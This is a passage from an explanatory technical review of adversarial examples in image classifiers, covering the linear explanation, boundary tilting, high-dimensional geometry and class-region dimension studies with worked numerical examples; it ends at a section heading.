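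Durgule's measurements of gradient direction fit a different cause in each network. He compared the gradients at successive steps using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the copy trained with a budget of 0.1, the similarity stayed high, as expected if pixels move steadily to their limits and stay there. For the copy trained on clean images, it started moderate and fell, which suggests jumping. An attacker could tell the two causes apart by counting the pixels at their limits, and could reduce the jumping by using smaller steps late in the run.

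The average loss can also level off while the attack is still making progress on individual images. In the copy trained with a budget of 0.1, some images changed label early and others only after many steps. An attack that stops when the average levels off may miss images that would have changed label a few steps later.

Durgule also concludes that the average loss is a poor guide to how well a network resists attack, but his figures don't support this. He compares losses from attacks with a budget of 0.1 to accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. The two copies trained on perturbed images ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, while one classified 8.35% of attacked test images correctly and the other 68.24%. At a budget of 0.1, their accuracies were also similar, 72.98% and 75.26%.

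A single PGD update was enough to cause most of the errors in the copy trained only on clean images. With three restarts of 20 steps each, PGD made it misclassify all 10,000 test images.

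## Why tiny changes to many pixels produce a confident wrong answer

The fast gradient sign method estimates the rise in the loss as a sum with one term for every pixel value, so the estimate can be large even when every term is small. Goodfellow and colleagues used this fact to explain adversarial examples. They argued that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas others had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

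### Many small pushes in one direction

An image file stores only whole grey levels. So if the classes are well separated, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when no pixel changes by more than one level.

A linear classifier can change its answer anyway. Suppose it has $n$ pixel values to weigh, and its weights have an average absolute size of $m$. A sign step like the one in the four-pixel example moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score, so the score rises by

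$$\varepsilon m n$$

The ℓ∞ size of this change is ε no matter how many pixels there are, but its effect grows with $n$.

In an example with invented weights, AlexNet's 150,528 input values run from 0 to 1 and every weight has an absolute size of 0.01. The score is the ostrich logit minus the bus logit. Shifting each value by ε = 0.007, or about 1.8 grey levels, in the direction of its weight's sign adds only 0.00007 per value, but raises the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5 in total. If the bus logit was ahead by 5, giving bus a 99.3% probability between the two classes, the ostrich logit is now ahead by about 5.5 and ostrich gets 99.6%.

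Now suppose an attacker tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether it goes up or down. About half of the pixels push the score up and half push it down, so only the surplus counts. For $n$ coin tosses the surplus is typically around $\sqrt{n}$, and the score moves by about

$$\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$$

which is 0.007 × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.03. The bus stays at 99.3%. The two patterns have exactly the same size in every norm, because each pixel moves by 0.007 in both. To overturn the 5-point lead, the computed pattern needs an ε of 0.0033, which is less than one grey level. The coin-toss pattern would need about 1.3, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

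A linear classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains other, much stronger signals. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture.

### Random noise against computed noise

Szegedy and colleagues had already measured this gap on handwritten digits in 2013. They computed perturbations with a root mean square change of about 0.06, which made the network get every digit wrong. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the typical change to a pixel was as large as the difference between black and white. People could hardly read these digits, yet 51% still got the right label. On the linear account, the noise did less damage because it was only about 16 times as strong as the perturbations, and in an MNIST image of 784 pixels it would have to be about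 28 times as strong, the square root of 784, to have the same effect.

The coin-toss argument is exact only for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a step in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest step to the decision boundary to change the label. This holds for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose boundaries don't curve much. The estimates closely matched measurements on several deep networks, which suggests that their boundaries are fairly flat near ordinary images.

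Fawzi and colleagues also studied the case between a single random direction and the full $d$-dimensional image space, where an attacker must find the best perturbation within $k$ randomly chosen directions. That perturbation needs to be about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as the shortest one in the full space. With a random 1% of the directions, it is only 10 times as long. An attacker can therefore do quite well while knowing little about where the boundary lies.

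The same geometry also predicts how far an image is from the nearest error, given how often the classifier fails in random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The boundary must then be about 0.23 away from the clean image. For an image of AlexNet's input size, the noise has a length of 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39, so it moves the image about 170 times as far as the nearest error. In the trained networks the paper tested, the distance to the nearest error was close to this linear prediction for most test images.

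### Where the confidence comes from

The smallest possible perturbation leaves an image just past the boundary, where the classifier has little confidence in the wrong label and a slight further change can undo it. How confident the classifier becomes beyond that point depends on how fast the logits keep moving. In the invented example, they move at a constant rate:

| ε | Grey levels | Ostrich logit minus bus logit | Probability of ostrich |
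|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 0.0033 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.004 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | +2.5 | 93% |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | +5.5 | 99.6% |

A change of 0.0033 brings the image to the boundary between bus and ostrich. Twice that change gives the ostrich the same 99.3% that the bus had at the start. In any linear classifier with two classes, doubling the change that reaches the boundary swaps the two classes' probabilities. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) calls the image at twice the distance the mirror image. So if a photograph is very close to the boundary, a confident mistake is very close too.

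The best-known example of a confident mistake is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then took one fast gradient sign step with an ε of 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about one grey level, and the network classified the result as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The sign method takes its whole step at once and doesn't stop at the boundary. (The pattern by itself, without the panda, came out as "nematode" with 8.2%.)

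Given these percentages, the classifier assigned gibbon at most 42.3% before the change and panda at most 0.7% after it, so the gap between their logits shifted by at least 5.3. One photograph doesn't show how often such a small change has such a large effect.

A deep network isn't linear, so its logits may not keep rising past the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network by tracking the ten logits for a handwritten "4" as ε went from −15 to 15. The curves were piecewise linear, and the same wrong class had the highest logit over wide ranges of ε. Most values of ε they tested are far outside what an image file can store, so the plot is better evidence about strange inputs than about faint perturbations. Carlini and Wagner provide more relevant evidence, having observed that the target class's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial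 example.

#### Classifiers that lose confidence

In its simplest form, a radial basis function (RBF) network stores a central example $\mu$ for each class and computes a confidence that falls with distance from it, for instance $\exp(-\beta \|x-\mu\|^2)$, where $x$ is the image and $\beta$ sets how quickly the confidence falls. Moving the image away from all the central examples therefore lowers the confidence in every class. A linear score, in contrast, keeps growing as long as the image keeps moving in the right direction.

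Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with an ε of 0.25. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They also gave several classifiers images of random static and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35% for the maxout network, with an average confidence of 92.8%, compared with 59.8% for a softmax classifier without hidden layers and 0% for the RBF network.

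These results support the claim that linear behaviour causes the misplaced confidence, but they don't offer much of a remedy. RBF units respond only near their centres, so they cope badly with ordinary variation in how an object looks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, and every one that resisted perturbations also did badly on its own training images. They concluded that the linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

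#### How stable the wrong label is

*Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable a wrong label is when part of the image is hidden. The researchers slid a small square over CIFAR-10 images and recorded the classifier's probabilities at each position. In their illustration, a 7 × 7 square hardly affected the label or confidence for a clean image, but confidence for the adversarial version dropped sharply at some positions. Across more than 1,800 test images and nine kinds of attack, the probabilities were more spread out for adversarial images than for clean ones.

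Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarial images lying close to the decision boundary, which is plausible for attacks that stop early. A 7 × 7 square covers about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, and in a linear classifier with evenly sized weights it would cancel about 5% of the perturbation's effect. If the ostrich leads by only 0.1 after a shift of 5.1, losing 5% of the shift returns the label to bus. If it leads by 5.5 after a shift of 10.5, the classifier is still 99.3% confident in ostrich after the same percentage loss. (This ignores the square's effect on the bus itself.) An attack that drives the confidence high should therefore be harder to detect this way. The detector that Li and colleagues built on the effect was more than 62% accurate in most of their tests and 96.5% at best, so the effect doesn't always separate adversarial images from clean ones.

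### How much a network could amplify a change

Before the linear explanation existed, Szegedy and colleagues had tried to account for the instability by looking at AlexNet layer by layer. They calculated how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The largest possible stretch is the layer's Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+r)\| \le L\,\|r\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r$$

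where $\phi$ is the function that the layer computes. For a layer of the form $\max(0, Wx+b)$, $L$ is at most the largest factor by which multiplying by $W$ can lengthen a vector. Adding $b$ to both outputs doesn't change their difference, and replacing negative numbers with zero can't increase it.

AlexNet's five convolutional layers can stretch a difference between two inputs by factors of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its last three layers by at most 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplied together, these bounds allow the eight layers to stretch a difference by a factor of up to about 790,000.

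That figure is an upper bound, and AlexNet may never come near it. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out. Suppose the logit for bus exceeds the logit for ostrich by 7. A perturbation of length $\|r\|$ can change the gap between two logits by at most √2 × 790,000 × $\|r\|$, so no perturbation shorter than about 0.000006 can change the label from bus to ostrich. The ostrich perturbations had a length of about 2.5, roughly 400,000 times that threshold, if the reported distortion is a root mean square. For lengths between those two values, the bound doesn't determine whether a perturbation can change the label.

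The product is too high because it combines the worst cases of all the layers, which may not occur together. Suppose one layer turns $(a, b)$ into $(3a, b)$ and the next turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, 3b)$. Each can triple a length, so the product is 9. But together they turn $(a, b)$ into $(3a, 3b)$, which is exactly 3 times as long, because the two layers stretch different directions.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how to correct for this. In an idealised case, each layer stretches one direction far more than any other, and the directions of neighbouring layers are unrelated. Each junction between two layers then reduces the bound to about $1/\pi$ of its value. AlexNet has seven such junctions, which would bring 790,000 down to about 260. Real layers don't fit this ideal. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) applied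 a correction of this kind to a network and reduced its bound from 36 million, the product for its layers, to 5.5 million. They thought the original figure was probably far above the true constant, but they also proved that calculating the true constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large networks.

Even the true Lipschitz constant would describe the worst image and the worst direction of change anywhere in the space. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) calculates bounds around particular images for AlexNet and two smaller networks. For small perturbations, these bounds are well below the usual ones, and they rise as the perturbation gets larger. They are more relevant to a photograph of a bus, but they are still only upper bounds on how much the output can change.

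### Fooling a linear classifier on photographs

If linear behaviour is the cause, a completely linear classifier should have the same weakness. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy trained one on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. He connected the resulting 12,288 numbers per picture directly to the 1,000 classes. Fooling this classifier requires no search, because the gradient of a class's score is that class's weights. To get the label "goldfish", he added a small fraction of the goldfish weights to the picture.

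The pictures looked almost unchanged. Karpathy admits that the mistakes are less impressive than AlexNet's, because the classifier's best accuracy was only 3.0%. But the experiment shows that a classifier can have this weakness without being deep or nonlinear.

He also varied the regularisation, the penalty on large weights during training. With a strong penalty, the weights were smooth, accuracy was 1.6%, and the pictures had to change noticeably before the classifier was fooled. With a very weak penalty, the weights looked noisy, accuracy was 2.8%, and changes that people could hardly see produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. Both classifiers were linear and had the same number of inputs, so something else made the second much easier to fool. A weaker penalty leaves larger weights, which increases the $m$ in εmn and explains part of the difference. Tanay and Griffin think that the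 pattern of the weights matters more.

### The case against the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin first object to the role of $n$. A perturbation's effect grows with the number of pixels, but the score of the unaltered image grows in proportion, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution.

One test of this used a linear classifier that tells threes from sevens. It was trained once on the usual 28 × 28 digits and once on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200, with a little noise added to both sets. Both versions got 2.7% of the test digits wrong. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, that is 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the perturbation needed per pixel was only about 6% smaller in images with 51 times as many pixels.

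They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. The shortest way to change its answer is to turn the black half grey and then white, which would change a person's answer too. The example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough by itself to produce adversarial examples. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a linear classifier can have them.

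Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that the two kinds of perturbation look different. The weights that separate threes from sevens resemble an average three minus an average seven, and the perturbations are plainly visible. The panda perturbation is faint and fine-grained, with no recognizable shape, so they doubt that the two have the same cause.

#### Boundary tilting

Their own explanation starts from the fact that photographs fill only a small part of image space. Suppose two numbers describe every picture. The first, $u$, measures a real difference between the classes and is −1 for every bus and +1 for every ostrich. The second, $v$, measures a pattern that natural photographs don't contain, so it is 0 for all of them.

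A classifier with the score $u$ labels every photograph correctly, and each bus is a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with the score $u + 10v$ gives the same labels, because $v$ is 0 in every photograph. But its boundary is tilted, so each bus is only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, away from it. The shortest perturbation that reaches this boundary changes $u$ by only 0.01, so the picture looks barely more like an ostrich. It also changes $v$ by 0.1, which adds a little of a pattern that means nothing to people. Testing on more natural photographs wouldn't reveal the difference between the two classifiers.

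Tanay and Griffin proved that this is always possible for linear classifiers when the data vary very little in some direction. For example, if the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the original boundary, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the images.

They attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which the classifier learns accidental details of its training images. To show this, they replaced 5% of the images in the black and white problem with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the classifier's direction was about 3° away from the line between the two class averages. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and was about 87° away. Its adversarial examples were then barely perceptible and fine-grained, much like the panda's, although the classifier was still linear. On the threes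 and sevens, weakening the penalty raised the angle from about 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest between those extremes. Karpathy's classifiers fit this explanation well.

The extension to deep networks was only a hypothesis in 2016. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide some support for it. They trained networks on an artificial visual problem where they knew the true boundary between the classes. They found adversarial examples almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When they allowed only perturbations that kept the image among the kinds of picture the problem can produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of those left were close to the true boundary, where the right answer is hard to see anyway. So most of the errors came from moving the image in directions in which the data don't vary.

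Their result is also evidence that overfitting isn't the whole cause, since they approximated training on unlimited data and still found these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also doubted overfitting because networks trained on different images often make the same mistakes. A boundary may tilt because no training image, however many there are, penalises the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt by adding images that do penalise it.

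### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

The dispute about $n$ depends on how the weights relate to natural images. In the enlarged digits, the weights form a smooth picture that matches the digits. Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging the images then increases the digit's score as much as the perturbation's effect. If the weights look like static, the contributions of a natural photograph's pixels to the score mostly cancel out, as in the coin tosses. The score then grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, while the effect of a computed perturbation grows with $n$, so the attacker's advantage grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

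The bus example at the start of this section assumed weights of this kind. With pixel values averaging 0.5 and weights of size 0.01, the photograph could have produced a score of about 750 if every pixel's contribution had the same sign. The lead was only 5 because the positive and negative contributions almost entirely cancelled.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived the same factor from the way weights are set before training. Programmers usually choose them at random, with a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that a unit's output stays on the same scale however many inputs it has. The shift εmn then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. For 150,528 inputs, weights of 1/388 would give a shift of 2.7 at an ε of 0.007, instead of 10.5. Overturning a 5-point lead would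 then take about 3.3 grey levels per pixel, which is still a small change.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth holds for almost all common network designs before training. In their experiments it persisted after ordinary training, but gradually vanished as they increased the penalty on large gradients. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that a network partly reverts to its random starting state away from its training data. Training on after the training loss reached its minimum could still raise test accuracy a little, but it made the gradients considerably larger and the network much easier to fool.

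## Why almost every image lies close to every class

The linear explanation shows how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large shift in a logit. It explains less about how a classifier divides up image space, and why every photograph that Szegedy and colleagues tried, including a bus and a building, was only a small change away from a region the classifier labels ostrich.

### Rare but dense pockets

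"Intriguing properties of neural networks" speculates that adversarial examples form "pockets" in image space, which random sampling around a photograph almost never hits but an optimiser can find. It compares these pockets to the rational numbers, which are the numbers that can be written as fractions. There is a fraction between any two points on a line, however close, yet fractions take up no length, so a point picked at random has no chance of being one. If errors were spread through image space in this way, a test set would practically never contain one, and AlexNet could do well on new photographs even with an error right next to each.

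The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true. AlexNet's logits change continuously, so if the bus logit is the highest for one image, it is also the highest for every image within some small distance. For the same reason, a misclassified image usually has a small ball of misclassified images around it, so errors take up some volume. This leaves a weaker claim, that errors fill a tiny share of the space but no photograph is far from one. Szegedy and colleagues didn't explain why that would be true.

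*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* records an explanation suggested that year by David Choi, a member of the Carnegie Mellon reading group. He pointed out that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so most images may be near some decision boundary. Shrinking a body by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 0.99 once for each dimension. In three dimensions, the body keeps 97% of its volume. In 150,528 dimensions, it keeps about one part in 10⁶⁵⁷, so practically all the volume was in the outermost 1%.

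### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, worked out this kind of idea for an artificial problem. Each input is a point in $n$ dimensions, drawn uniformly from one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. Then they attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that the correct label couldn't change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

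The explanation is a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. For the inner sphere it works like this:

1. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. With 500 dimensions that is 0.045.
2. Pick any direction and call it north. A point's height above the equator is then just one coordinate, so about 95% of all points lie within 0.09 of the equator.
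3. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and all the errors sit in a cap around the north pole. To contain 1% of the points, the cap has to start at a height of only $2.33/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.10. A point on the equator is therefore about 0.10 away from an error. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the same cap would start at a height of 0.98, and the distance would be 1.27.
4. A known theorem of geometry says that a cap keeps the errors as far from other points as possible, on average. Any other arrangement puts them closer.

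So for an error set that covers a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. Nothing in the argument depends on the classifier, and it works for any region, not only for errors. The table gives the distance for regions of different sizes.

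| Share of the sphere in the region | Distance, 500 dimensions | Distance, 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.213 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.268 | 0.015 |

Making the region ten million times smaller increases the distance by a factor of only about 2.6. If images behaved like points on this sphere, the ostrich region would be close to nearly every image, whether the classifier labeled one image in a thousand "ostrich" or one in a billion. The same would be true of the goldfish region.

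This also makes the problem hard to fix by training. In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance to the nearest error for a classifier with a 1% error rate requires cutting that rate to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three quite different designs. Wherever they could measure both the error rate and the distance to the nearest error, the distance was about as large as the error rate allowed.

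A classifier can avoid adversarial examples by making no errors at all. One of the three designs squares its units' inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned a boundary that lies entirely between the two spheres, so it had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the boundary was in the wrong place along more than half of its 500 axes, although the estimated error rate was no higher than about one in 100 billion. The deviations along the axes cancel out for a random point, but not when an attacker moves the point along the axes where the boundary is misplaced.

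### Do photographs behave like points on a sphere?

The argument assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that real data may look more like a structured surface.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, and the result limits their explanation. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors from the 1% of digits at one extreme of the direction in which digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the nearest error was only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times as far away as the network's, at a slightly higher error rate. A cut across a direction in which digits hardly vary, which is Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, produced a set that contained only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084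 away on average.

#### The objection from human vision

Later theorems dropped the sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe one by Shafahi and colleagues that covers all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It says that a randomly chosen image of a class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

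$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

provided that the classifier gives that class less than half of the space. Here $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough to fool the classifier on at least 99.3% of them. In an image with 150,528 values, that is a typical change of 0.7 grey levels.

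The theorem holds for any classifier whatsoever, which is the trouble with it. People classify images too, and Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that people are very good at it even when someone adds small perturbations. If high dimension alone made adversarial examples unavoidable, human vision should suffer from them as well. (It might, to some extent. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person, and the Carnegie Mellon notes already wondered how one would run the test.)

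Pal and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at $U$. They prove that if some classifier resists perturbations of size ε on nearly all images, at least one class has nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. So if people are robust, photographs must be packed into a tiny part of image space. $U$ is then enormous, and the impossibility theorem guarantees nothing. They also prove a converse: if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though the proof doesn't provide a practical way to train one.

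Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed by calculating the volume of a box around each class, using pictures of seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated images at several resolutions. For the seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the volume averaged about $e^{-2.91n}$, where $n = 27{,}648$ is the number of pixel values. With that volume, the theorem gives no useful bound until the typical pixel changes by about 96% of the range from black to white. The perturbations that fooled their networks typically changed pixels by between 0.1% and 1% of that range. The volumes are rough, since most of the images in each box were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to explain perturbations this small.

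Dimension still matters, although the reason is unclear. The same researchers trained 192 networks on the three sets, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and the change per pixel needed to fool them fell as the resolution rose. The researchers had scaled these images down from detailed photographs, whereas Tanay and Griffin had enlarged digits. Forcing a label chosen in advance took only a slightly larger change than producing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. The sphere argument predicts this result for a chosen label such as "ostrich". Yet its assumptions fail for these images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

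### A theorem about networks with random weights

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) examines the design of the networks. Its theorem makes no assumption about how images are distributed. It applies to a fixed input whose values all lie between -1 and 1, when the network's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, as they are before training. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step then changes the label, and the length of the step doesn't depend on how many values the input has.

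The outline of the proof is short. For a random network, three things are very likely:

- The output, whose sign gives the label, is no larger than some constant $a$.
- The gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant $C$.
- The gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$.

So the gradient stays at least $2C/3$ long over that distance, and following it downhill (or uphill, if the output is negative) changes the output by at least

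$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. Showing that one straight step also works takes more care.

The ℓ2 length of an image grows with the square root of the number of values $N$, as long as most of them aren't near zero. A step of constant length is therefore about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the image's length, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially the smallest possible size, since even a random linear classifier needs a change of that order. For 150,528 values, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.26%, and DeepFool needed 0.19% on the trained GoogLeNet. Because the constant is unknown, the two figures may well be close by luck.

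Earlier proofs covered networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Daniely proved in 2025 that convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but the proof put them at a larger distance and gave no way to find them. The new result assumes a fixed number of layers and little growth in the number of channels from one layer to the next. AlexNet fits this second condition poorly, because it goes from 3 colour channels to 96. The result also requires a smooth function in place of AlexNet's $\max(0, \cdot)$, although Daniely and Mehalel expect it to extend to $\max(0, \cdot)$ as well. It covers only two classes, so it doesn't address steering an image towards one chosen class among many, such as "ostrich".

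An untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so none of them can be wrong, and the theorem shows only that they are unstable. Training replaces the random weights with weights that depend on the data and on each other, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem does show that the instability can arise without any fault in the training data or procedure, because it exists before training starts. This fits the suggestion by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that, away from its training images, a trained network partly keeps its random starting behaviour. Experiments are needed to show whether training removes, preserves or worsens the instability.

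### How much of image space one class takes up

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all possible images that a trained network assigns to a given class with a probability above 90%. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. They hypothesize that it has far too many dimensions, fills nearly all of image space, and therefore lies close to any image.

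Nobody can list all the images in such a set, so they sampled it. Each sample starts as random static, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The procedure then changes the pixels as a targeted attack would, but with no limit on the size of the change, and stops as soon as the probability of the chosen class, say "cat", passes 90%. They repeated this up to a million times per class.

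They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the result is 2. If one direction has a variance of 10 and two others each have a variance of 1, the result is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

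The other measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. The second nearest is typically about 41% farther away in two dimensions, 3.5% in 20 dimensions and 0.14% in 500. The dimension can therefore be estimated from the observed ratios, but in high dimensions the estimate is too low unless there are impossibly many samples, so this method's figures for the networks' sets are lower limits.

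| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Same for photographs | Neighbour method | Same for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
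| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The first two networks are ordinary classifiers, and standard attacks make them misclassify every test image. The threshold for ImageNet was 80% instead of 90%. CLIP is a network from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its threshold was a similarity of 0.6, about twice what a real photograph gets for a simple description. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". All the CLIP samples looked like static to people.

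Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a network confidently assigns to "cat" exponentially many images that no person would. They agree with Gilmer and colleagues that high dimension is the cause, but they mean the dimension of the network's own class regions, which training could change, rather than that of the data or the number of pixels.

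#### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, they model a class region as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, centred at a random point in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent at all. It shrinks steadily as $d$ grows, which is the point of the model. The second term covers the distance that remains in the other directions if the ellipsoid doesn't reach far enough.

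For $D$ = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one, with half-axes drawn evenly between 6 and 30. The formula agrees with the first figure, but for the second it gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, where 19.3 is the root mean square of the half-axes. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 52, so the reported 50 is right for the model and the formula is a poor approximation in the full-dimensional case.

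Even with the correct figure, the model doesn't explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7. Standard attacks on CIFAR-10 can change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels, which is an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.7. A random point in the model is much closer to the ellipsoid than to another random point, which is about 22.6 away, but the ellipsoid is still four times as far as a standard attack can reach.

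#### Eighteen networks

If the hypothesis is right, networks that resist attack better should have lower-dimensional class regions, and random images should be farther from lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under strong attacks, and it ranged from 0% to over 71% across the 18 networks.

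Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance from the random starting image rose from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Even for the best networks, the participation ratio stayed well above the 10 or so dimensions of natural photographs, and most samples still looked like noise. Only the classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognizable samples. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, looked like those animals.

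#### Do the samples simply stay where they started?

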